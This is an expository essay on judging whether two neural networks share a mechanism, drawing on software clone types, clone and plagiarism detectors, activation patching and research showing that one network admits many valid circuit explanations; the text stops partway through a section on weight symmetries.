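# Judging whether two neural networks share a mechanism: lessons from software clone detection

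## Code clones, neural circuits and the question of sameness

Clone detection is the branch of software engineering that looks for identical or similar pieces of code. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Researchers in both fields have to judge sameness. An engineer wants to know whether two pieces of code are really one piece in two places. An interpretability researcher has two networks that give the same answers and an explanation of how the first one does it, but no guarantee that the explanation holds for the second. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to carry clone detection over to neural networks as a whole, so any lessons have to come from comparing the two literatures.

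Two neural networks can give the same answers without sharing a mechanism, meaning the way a network computes its answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models of the same design on a simple task, picking the right name to finish a sentence. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Five of the models differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. In each of those five, two internal parts were enough to carry the answer. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, needed three. At least by that count, its mechanism differed from that of the other five, although its behaviour was nearly identical.

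Researchers need to know whether two models share a mechanism because they study a few models and want to draw conclusions about many. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing in this way, and that doing so depends on the harder question of what it means for two models to have the "same" internal machinery.

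Auditors face a more practical version of the problem when they build a monitoring tool on a base model and would rather not rebuild it for each successor. The developer may train the released base model further into a chat model, and someone else may turn it into a reasoning model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested one such tool, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values and flags harmful requests, by fitting it on four base models and applying it unchanged to two successors of each. The internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the classifier's AUC (the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

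Feature dictionaries, which break a model's internal values into recurring patterns, have a less consistent record. In earlier work that Tsatsos reviews, dictionaries built on base models worked almost as well as purpose-built ones on the chat version of Mistral-7B, but poorly on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B. Published analyses already rely on this kind of reuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary from the base model to examine misbehaving fine-tuned models. Even when a tool still works after the extra training, this shows only that one readable signal survived, and the computation that produces the signal may have changed.

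### What engineers count as a clone

Programmers often copy code. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, report estimates that 5% to 20% of a large software system duplicates other parts of it, and about 50% in one COBOL system. People usually look for these clones to find bugs. If someone copies a routine that contains a mistake, fixing one copy leaves the other broken. Other changes may also need repeating in each copy. Removing the copies isn't always wise, though, since some programmers clone code deliberately and a working duplicate can be safer than a clever shared routine. Clone detection also helps to catch plagiarism and copyright infringement, and to identify malware by matching parts of one malicious program family against another. In all these uses, knowing something about one piece of code gives people a reason to examine or act on another.

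Engineers argue about where exactly similarity begins, but Roy, Zibran and Koschke (2014), in *The Vision of Software Clone Management*, describe a four-step scale that most of the field accepts. A short function in the language C is enough to show it. This one adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        s = s + i;
    return s;
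}
```

A Type-1 clone has the same text apart from layout and comments.

```c
int total(int n) {
    int s = 0;    // running sum
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) s = s + i;
    return s;
}
```

A Type-2 clone keeps the structure but may also change the names, the data types and the literal values.

```c
int addUp(int limit) {
    int acc = 0;
    for (int k = 1; k <= limit; k++)
        acc = acc + k;
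    return acc;
}
```

In a Type-3 clone someone has edited the copy further, adding, deleting or changing whole statements.

```c
int addUp(int limit) {
    int acc = 0;
    for (int k = 1; k <= limit; k++) {
        if (k == 13) continue;
        acc = acc + k;
    }
    return acc;
}
```

A Type-4 clone does the same job with different code.

```c
int total(int n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
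}
```

The Type-3 version skips the number 13, so from 13 upwards it returns a different answer from the original. It is still a clone, because the first three types concern how the code is written and don't require equal behaviour. The Type-4 version shares almost no text with the original but agrees with it for every n from zero up, as long as the numbers fit in the computer's integers. Below zero they can differ. For n = −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. So even in this textbook example, the two versions compute the same function only over some range of inputs, which somebody has to choose.

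The comparison with networks also starts to get awkward here. By analogy, two networks that give the same answers look like Type-4 clones before anyone has examined their internals. Type-4 clones are the hardest for an engineer to detect, but an interpretability researcher starts with two networks already known to behave alike. After finding the loop inside one network, the researcher wants to know whether the other contains the loop or the formula, and Type 4 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

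Clone detectors differ mostly in what they compare. The simplest tools compare text, usually line by line, perhaps after removing comments. Others first split the program into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as a keyword, a name or a symbol. If the tool then replaces every name with one placeholder, `total` and `addUp` become the same sequence of tokens. *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues, 2023) counted 80 tools and found that most of the proposed techniques work on tokens.

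A third option is the abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how a program's expressions and statements nest. For example, `s = s + i` becomes an assignment with an addition underneath it. Tools search these trees for matching subtrees. The program dependence graph (PDG) records dependencies instead of nesting. Its nodes are statements, and its edges show which statements depend on others for data or control, so swapping two unrelated lines does not change the graph. Some tools compare compiled code, or summary figures such as the number of branches.

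Finally, one can compare the programs' runtime behaviour. For n = 4, the loop's running sum passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula computes 20 and halves it. Both return 10, so the programs match if one compares only their outputs but differ if one also compares their intermediate values.

### What a network has in place of code

A neural network's weights are numbers set during training and then fixed. Its activations are the numbers its parts produce on a particular input, and they change with the input.

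The networks in this report are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplies much of the vocabulary for describing them. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which here are units of text, often a word or part of one. Each token gets a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream is a shared channel that does no computing of its own. Each layer of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in.

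Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to each token's stream. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, and it "attends" to the token it copies from. An MLP block is a small network of neurons that processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a more likely next token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

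Because every component writes into the same stream, a later one can use the output of any earlier one. These connections form a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another wrote. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for most of the network's performance on some task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this definition depends on the method. Drawing the graph differently, or choosing the edges by another rule, produces a different circuit.

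The best-known example is a grammatical task called indirect-object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits over the wrong one. They propose that the model finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

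They also traced that procedure to particular heads. At the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has already occurred. Another group carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps a third group, the name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The full circuit, including supporting and backup heads, has 26 heads in seven classes. When the team replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages that carry no information about the names, the circuit kept 87% of the original lead.

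### Finding a circuit by patching

The standard tool for this work is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain at length in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It takes three runs of the model. In the first, the experimenter runs the clean sentence about John and Mary and saves every activation. The second run uses a corrupted sentence, such as one ending "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The third repeats the corrupted sentence, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run. If the answer shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries information that affects the answer. The experimenter then repeats the third run for each of the other components in the network.

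*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, expresses the size of the swing as a fraction:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{p - k}{c - k}$$

Here c is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on the clean sentence, k is the same difference on the corrupted sentence, and p is the difference after patching. In an invented example, c is 4, k is −4, and p is 2 after patching a certain head. Patching that head restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, of the behaviour.

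The result depends on the choice of sentences, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between them. A head that registers "a name should come next" behaves the same way in both sentences above, so patching misses it, however important it is.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Moving clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how these tests can differ with a toy circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both inputs, denoising finds only C, because restoring A alone leaves B corrupted, while noising finds all three. If C needs only one input, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because corrupting A alone leaves B intact.

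Real networks contain that second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who tests one of two identical models by noising and the other by denoising could therefore find different circuits in them, though neither paper puts it this way.

Differing definitions cause similar trouble. The circuit of 26 heads and the set of three heads at the start of this section come from the same model and the same task. Wang and colleagues tried to include every head that takes part, whereas He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the answer when their activations are replaced with those from another sentence. Both results can be right, but the two counts are not comparable.

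Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and found that some of the heads driving its output don't attend to the two names. This suggested more complex behaviour than in the small model. A year later, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reported that the circuit does replicate in GPT-2 medium, "with minor differences". One of these is a head that seems to push down the score of the repeated name directly. Whether that counts as the same circuit depends on which differences are considered minor, and neither paper had a fixed standard for this. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later used the same task on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

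### The network as a compiled program

Interpretability researchers already compare neural networks to software. Elhage and colleagues liken their work to trying to recover readable source code from the compiled program a machine runs. Chris Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to the compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron, or a direction in activation space, to a variable.

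The analogy between neural networks and compiled programs is good, and it makes borrowing from clone detection look natural, since programmers already compare compiled programs. But it fails in a few ways that matter for judging whether two networks share a mechanism.

Unlike ordinary software, a trained neural network has no source code written by a person. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how people make ordinary software by writing down goals or a design, then writing source code and compiling it. A reverse engineer who recovers source code from a compiled program can sometimes check the result against the original. Training produces weights with no source code behind them, so there may be no fact about which pieces were meant as units. A clone detector can take a function straight from a file because a programmer has already marked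 where it starts and stops. Someone comparing circuits has to find the pieces by experiment first, and any error in finding them carries into the comparison.

Networks also lack names and comments. Compiled programs often lack them too, and Olah treats finding meaningful variables as the central task in both fields. Networks are harder to interpret in one respect, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as if one memory location held different variables at different times. Trott notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 in one model to do the same job as head 3 in another, even if the two models had the same architecture and training data. In clone-detection terms, it is as though every program's identifiers had been scrambled. Type-2 differences are therefore the norm, and a comparison method must be able to ignore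 them.

The last difference is that a statement is either in a program or not, whereas an attention head can contribute to a circuit by varying amounts. The weakest heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe account for about 1% of the model's lead. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off for what counts as part of a circuit, and that choice can determine whether two networks are judged to share a mechanism. In one language model that He and colleagues followed through the second half of its training, the smallest set of heads that carried the answer went from two to three and back to two while accuracy stayed the same, with the required success rate set at 95%. This could happen without any change in the network's method if one pair of heads slipped from just above the required rate to just below it.

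## Choosing which kind of sameness to test

The cut-off for counting a head as part of a circuit is one of several choices that can decide the result of a comparison before anyone measures anything. Security researchers have had to think about the others because they often compare compiled programs, or binary code, without the source. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (Haq and Caballero, 2019) reviews 61 methods for doing this and classifies each by the relation it tests, the size of the pieces it compares and how many pieces it compares at once.

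Two pieces of binary code are identical if they have the same representation, for example the same bytes. This is quick to check but not much use alone, because compiling the same source twice with the same settings can produce different files, since the compiler may write the date into them. Two pieces are equivalent if they do exactly the same thing. Haq and Caballero give the example of two processor instructions that both set a register to zero, one by moving a zero into it and the other by taking the exclusive-or of the register with itself. These are equivalent only if we ignore the processor's status flags, which the exclusive-or changes and the move doesn't. Two pieces are similar if their text, structure or behaviour is close enough, and each method needs its own measure of closeness.

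Methods that tolerate more kinds of change generally need more computation. Checking equivalence is practical only for small pieces of code, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs.

Many methods therefore compare small pieces and combine the results. If every block of instructions in one function is identical to its counterpart in another, and the blocks connect in the same way, the functions are identical too. If the blocks are only similar, the functions may behave differently, because one small difference in a block can change the result of the whole function. In the summing loop from the previous section, changing `i <= n` to `i < n` leaves almost all the code the same, but for n = 4 the function now returns 6 instead of 10. Functions can also be equivalent without having similar parts, as the loop and the formula n(n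 + 1)/2 show. So a researcher who finds name-copying heads in two language models has found similar parts, but still has to test whether the two circuits do the same thing.

Comparisons also differ in how many pieces of code they involve. A one-to-one comparison is usually used to find what changed between two versions of a program, as when comparing a base model with its fine-tune. One-to-many methods are used to search a collection for a known piece, such as a function with a security hole. The equivalent for networks is looking for GPT-2 small's name circuit in other models. Many-to-many methods are used to sort a collection into groups, as when sorting networks trained from different seeds by mechanism. This last kind has the highest risk of false matches. Nine seeds make 36 pairs, so a test that wrongly matches one differing pair in twenty would produce about two false matches even if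 no two seeds shared a mechanism.

### Clone researchers disagree about clones

The four clone types are less clearly defined than they look. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that the field has no precise definition of a clone. The usual definition, which Ira Baxter gave as a joke at a workshop, is that clones are pieces of code that are similar "according to some definition of similarity".

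Types 3 and 4 cause the most trouble because their definitions differ between papers. In 1993, Carter and colleagues described a Type-3 clone as very similar code with small changes that adapt it to a new function, and a Type-4 clone as functionally identical code, perhaps by a programmer who didn't know that the first version existed. Roy, Cordy and Koschke, whose 2009 definitions later papers often cite, described a Type-3 clone as a copied fragment with changed, added or removed statements, and a Type-4 clone as code that performs the same computation through different syntax. If two programmers independently wrote the same function word for word, it could be a Type-4 clone under the 1993 definition but not under the 2009 one.

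The 2009 definition of Type 3 also sets no limit on the number of edits. Someone could rewrite a copied function line by line, keeping its behaviour, until none of the original text was left, and nobody could say which edit changed the pair from Type 3 to Type 4.

"The same computation" is also ambiguous, since the loop and the formula produce the same outputs but different intermediate values. Wagner et al. (2016) objected to the phrase for a different reason. They wanted to study code that does similar things, so they proposed the broader term "functionally similar clone".

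These disputes affect actual judgements. In *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, Kapser, Anderson and colleagues (2007) asked eight clone researchers at a workshop to judge 20 candidate clones from the database system PostgreSQL, each by their own definition. Only ten of the candidates got the same answer from at least seven of the judges. Their discussion afterwards showed that they had noticed the same features but drawn opposite conclusions. Some accepted a pair because the code was idiomatic, and others rejected it for that reason. The study was small, and yes-or-no answers may have exaggerated the split. Still, it suggests that studying the code more carefully would not have made the judges agree, because they were applying different criteria.

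### The four types applied to networks

Nobody seems to have published a version of the four types for neural networks. The table below pairs each definition with its nearest counterpart by analogy, and no study has tested these pairings.

| Type | Two pieces of code | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same text apart from layout and comments | Identical weights |
| 2 | Same structure, but names, data types and literal values may differ | Identical weights after reordering and rescaling units |
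| 3 | A copy with statements added, changed or removed | An edited copy, such as a fine-tune |
| 4 | Different code that does the same job | The same behaviour by any means |

Type 2 is stricter for networks than for code. Reordering a network's hidden units, or rescaling them in a way that later weights undo, leaves its outputs unchanged, whereas a Type-2 clone in code may contain a different number and so return a different answer. Type 3 is harder to apply to networks. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, but sharing an origin is different from sharing a mechanism. Fine-tuning can also change every weight slightly, while a programmer usually edits only a few lines, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much of the mechanism has changed.

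Two networks trained from different seeds don't fit the table well. Neither is a copy of the other, and reordering the units won't generally make their weights match. If they behave alike, they are Type-4 clones, but Type 4 doesn't distinguish the loop from the formula. Researchers usually want to claim that the networks run the same algorithm with different wiring. That claim is narrower than Type 4 and broader than Type 3, and the software definitions are weakest in that range.

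Researchers have built such pairs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, writing one of six procedures directly into each network. Four of the procedures sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva generated 100 networks for each procedure, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks are at least 96% accurate. The networks form one group when grouped by behaviour, two by general approach and six by exact procedure.

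Sun and Toneva's theory defines sameness relative to a level of detail. At one extreme, the explanation is a complete description of the network, so only a network with the same weights implements it, which is more or less Type 1. At the other extreme, the explanation treats the network as a single box between input and output, so any network with the right outputs implements it, as in Type 4. Anyone who says that networks trained from two seeds learned the same algorithm has to choose a level between these.

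### When two programs are the same algorithm

Computer scientists have tried to define when two ordinary programs implement the same algorithm. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats an algorithm as a group of programs that are "essentially the same", but concedes that deciding which programs belong together is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single way of grouping programs can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

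One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeats one step until it reaches the answer. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller one. All three give 4 for 44 and 12, but they produce different numbers along the way. Division leaves remainders of 8, 4 and 0, while subtraction produces 32, 20, 8, 4 and 4. The third version gets from 44 to 4 in one step, because 44 is 4 away from 48, a multiple of 12.

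People call all of these the Euclidean algorithm, but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division could carry it out. Whether two versions count as the same can also depend on the level of description. On a very simple machine that stores each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program. Similarly, one researcher could describe a network as dividing and another could describe it as subtracting repeatedly, with both descriptions fitting the same weights.

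Which kind of sameness to test also depends on the purpose. Blass and colleagues note that a large difference in memory use may matter to someone programming phones but not full-size computers, while a mathematician extending the method to polynomials cares mainly about the idea. Similarly, an auditor who wants to reuse a monitoring tool on another network needs the same information to be readable in the same place in both. A scientist asking whether training tends to find the same solution needs to check whether the networks carry out the same steps, wherever in the network they happen.

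Small differences can also add up. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers into place one at a time, and then merging the stacks. If every stack holds one paper, this is mergesort. If a single stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort, which most programmers would call a different algorithm. Yet making the stacks slightly bigger doesn't seem to create a new algorithm. So algorithm A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C.

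When a comparison of networks allows some tolerance, a chat model can match its base model, and a reasoning model can match the chat model, without the reasoning model matching the base. Sorting seeds into groups by mechanism is therefore risky, because two seeds in the same group may not match each other.

Blass and colleagues argue that no single definition of sameness serves every purpose, but they expect useful definitions for particular purposes. A researcher can still get a usable answer by fixing a purpose and a level, as long as nobody then uses that answer for another purpose.

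### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

For networks, Trott proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Functional: the components do the same job.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way.
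- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

As an example of a test for the functional axis, Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests checking whether knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. Trott thinks this is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence.

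Trott applied the positional and developmental axes to 1-back heads, which are attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds of Pythia in each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token.

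Strong 1-back attention tended to appear at a similar time across models, between about 512 and 2,000 training steps. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, although larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest models they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their position varied even more between models of different sizes.

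The same heads therefore correspond closely on one axis and loosely on another. The correlations call for some caution, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the results do not establish whether the heads correspond on the functional axis, the one Trott considers essential.

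### One network, many explanations

Choosing an axis and a level may still not give a single answer, because several explanations of one network can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own.

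They then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could be performing. There is often more than one possibility, because an activation is a number and somebody has to decide which values count as "true". For example, a hypothetical neuron might add its two inputs, A and B, and output 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if both 1 and 2 count as true, but "A and B" if only 2 does. An interpretation of the whole circuit is valid if the choices for all its neurons fit together. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

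Starting from a known algorithm didn't narrow down the possible explanations. The team took two ways of computing XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched the network for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps and tested every candidate with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

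In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

Suppose two teams each receive an exact copy of the XOR network. They could find different circuits and algorithms, all of them valid, and conclude that the networks have different mechanisms even though every weight is the same. Finding different explanations in two networks is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. The evidence is stronger if the researchers also test the first network's explanation on the second network and it fails.

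Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that large language models may behave differently, but the problem seems to persist in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Roughly, a large network has so many possible sets of connections that some of them add up to nearly the same output.

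In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives in three language models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote every subset of them (4,096 in all) with their values from a simpler question, whose answer in the *Lion King* example was Simba. Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that each had the same effect on its own. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

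### What to write down first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers declare which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Researchers comparing two networks need to declare slightly more.

A claim that two networks share a mechanism should name the relation, such as equivalent function or similar position, and the level of description, such as neurons, heads or the steps of a procedure. It should also specify the task inputs. Makou and colleagues obtained structurally different circuits from the same model, on the same copying task, by changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were.

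A claim that two models share a mechanism needs to state a direction. If model B's circuit contains everything in model A's and more, "B has A's mechanism" can be true while "A has B's mechanism" is false. Blass and colleagues observe a similar asymmetry in ordinary speech. Someone who finally understands a detailed program may exclaim that it is "just the same as" a simpler one, but would hardly say the simpler one is just the same as the detailed one.

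The last item is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. He and colleagues found that two heads were enough for a 90% success rate in all five of the models that differ only in seed. For a 95% success rate, some models needed two heads and others needed three. Someone who picked the threshold after seeing these results could report either that the models agree or that they disagree.

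A claim that covers all five points might read: "On sentences built like the one about John and Mary, every head in model A's circuit has a counterpart in model B that does the same job, and patching either head shifts the answer by the same amount, to within 10%." Model B could still have other heads that help with the task but have no counterpart in A.

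## Removing differences that do not matter

Most clone detectors first rewrite the code in a standard form to remove unwanted differences, such as those in layout and names. Engineers call this normalisation. How much they remove depends on the type of clone they want to find. They must discard variable names to find Type-2 clones, but keep them to find Type-1 clones.

### Placeholders and repeated tokens

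*CCFinder* (Kamiya, Kusumoto and Inoue, 2002) describes one of the best-known token-based clone detectors. The tool splits the source files into tokens, drops spaces and comments, and joins the rest into one long sequence. It then applies language-specific rewriting rules and replaces every type, variable and constant with the same placeholder. If the placeholder is `$`, both `s = s + i;` and `acc = acc + k;` become `$ = $ + $ ;`. The tool finds repeated stretches using a suffix tree, an index of all the sequence's endings in which endings that start alike share a branch. Finally, it converts the matches back into line numbers.

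CCFinder took roughly three minutes to process the source code of JDK, a Java library of about 570,000 lines, on an ordinary PC of the time. With a minimum match of 30 tokens, it found two files that were identical except for three names. According to their comments, a code generator had produced both, so an engineer without the generator would have to make every change by hand in each file.

This method still detects a copy that has been renamed or reformatted, but an inserted statement can make it miss one. The summing function from the first section has 36 tokens, so its renamed copy passes a 30-token minimum. The Type-3 version, which skips the number 13, shares only two runs of tokens with the original, one of 26 and one of 6, and both are below the minimum.

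The placeholder also hides a real difference. `cost = price + tax;` becomes `$ = $ + $ ;` too, although it doesn't add anything to a running total. Brenda Baker's parameterised matching avoids this by accepting a match only if one consistent renaming turns the first piece into the second. This seems clearly better but may not matter much in practice. MOSS's developers tried a similar technique in their plagiarism detection service and found that a single placeholder worked just as well if they raised the minimum match length by one unit.

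### Fingerprints that survive editing

MOSS has to compare every submission with every other, and storing every short run of tokens from all of them would take too much space. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, explain how it keeps a small sample of each document, chosen so that two copies keep the same sample. Take the line `while (i <= n) s = s + i;`. With V in place of every name, it has twelve tokens:

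```
while ( V <= V ) V = V + V ;
```

The first step cuts this into ten overlapping runs of three tokens, starting with `while ( V` and `( V <=`. A hash function turns each run into a number, always the same number for the same run. Suppose the ten numbers are 62, 35, 81, 17, 90, 44, 28, 73, 51 and 66. The algorithm then slides a window of four numbers along the list and keeps the smallest in each window. The smallest number is 17 in the first four windows and 28 in the last three, so the line's fingerprints are 17 and 28.

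If a student pastes the line below fifty new ones, the windows inside it still contain the same numbers, so both fingerprints remain. Keeping every fourth number would fail here, because one added token shifts the position of every number after it. If the student changes `<=` to `<`, three runs change, including the one numbered 17, but the fingerprint 28 remains.

For runs of k tokens and windows of w numbers, two documents that share a stretch of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is six here, always share a fingerprint. Moving large blocks around doesn't affect this guarantee. However, `V = V + V ;` is itself six tokens long and occurs in many programs, so a real system needs a much larger k. Schleimer and colleagues report that each kind of document has a fairly sharp threshold for k, just below which obvious false matches become common. They base this on looking through results, not on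 formal experiments.

### Comparing trees

Tree-based detectors parse the code first. A tool that Baxter and colleagues published in 1998 hashes every subtree of the abstract syntax tree (AST), leaving names out of the hash so that renamed copies go into the same bucket. It then compares only subtrees in the same bucket, rather than every possible pair.

Trees also allow for larger gaps than tokens do. *Software Similarity Analysis* (Collberg, 2011) treats a clone as a tree pattern with holes that matches in more than one place. The expression `(5 + (a + b)) * (7 + (c + 9))` contains the pattern `? + (? + ?)` twice. Each hole can stand for an entire subtree, so the pattern would still match if someone replaced `b` with a long calculation. In a token detector, that calculation would be a run of unmatched tokens in the middle.

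In *DECKARD*, Jiang, Misherghi and colleagues replaced each tree with a list of counts, one for each kind of node. In their example, one loop fills an array with zeros and another fills a differently named array with empty strings. Each loop has six identifiers, two literals, and one each of seven other kinds of node, so both get the list (6, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A small edit to a tree changes only a few counts, so DECKARD can find near-copies by looking for similar lists. It does this quickly by using a hash function that tends to put similar lists in the same bucket.

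Different trees can have the same counts, though. Parentheses aren't counted, so `(a + b) * c` and `a + (b * c)` each have one addition, one multiplication and three names. But if a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4, the first equals 20 and the second 14. DECKARD can also count small patterns of parent and child nodes, which distinguishes the two expressions.

No representation is best at everything. In a comparison of six detectors on eight C and Java programs, reviewed by Zakeri-Nasrabadi and colleagues, the text and token tools found more of the real clones than the tree and graph tools did, but also reported more false ones. One person judged all the candidates, which is a weakness given how much clone experts disagree.

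### Undoing a deliberate disguise

Programmers who copy code for their own use usually have no reason to hide it, but students who plagiarise do. Collberg notes that the students' code still has to look reasonable. Renaming `windowSize` to `sizeOfWindow` is safe, but renaming it to `x93` would attract attention. Software can now make the changes for students, so detectors need stronger normalisation to recognise the copies.

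*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short Java function that prints square roots. Changing its `for` loop to a `while` loop and merging two statements into one doesn't affect what it prints. But after these edits, no three tokens in a row match the original, so a detector that requires at least three consecutive matching tokens reports 0% similarity.

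Their tool, Nocte, undoes such changes before JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector, compares the programs. It converts each program into a graph that combines the AST with the order of evaluation and the dependencies between statements, then applies 14 rewriting rules. One rule turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, and another replaces each variable that is used only once with its value. Nocte repeats each rule until there is nothing more to change. It also deletes code that has no effect and puts the statements in a fixed order that respects their dependencies. Finally, it turns the graph back into tokens for JPlag.

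Maisch and colleagues tested this on 1,037 student programs and 540 disguised copies. They measured the gap between the median similarity of a copy to its original and the median similarity of unrelated programs. When the disguise was inserted dead code, Nocte produced gaps of 80 to 99 percentage points. So did an earlier method, from *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, which uses program dependence graphs to find dead code and undo the reordering of statements. When the disguise restructured the code, Nocte produced gaps of 76 to 92 points, while the earlier method did no better than plain JPlag. This second result somewhat overstates how well Nocte handles restructuring, because the test used only kinds that Nocte's rules cover, although separate software made the changes.

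Neither method helped much against rewriting by GPT-4. GPT-4's disguises were weaker than the other two kinds. On one assignment, plain JPlag gave them a median similarity of 61%, against about 20% for the others. But they were harder to undo, partly because GPT-4 sometimes changed the algorithm. A simple rule can turn one kind of loop into another, but it can't turn the summing loop into n(n + 1)/2. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may well disguise code more thoroughly.

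### Different weights, same function

Neural networks have their own versions of renaming and reformatting. Researchers call a change to the weights that leaves the network's function alone a symmetry, and a tiny layer is enough to show two of them. It uses ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

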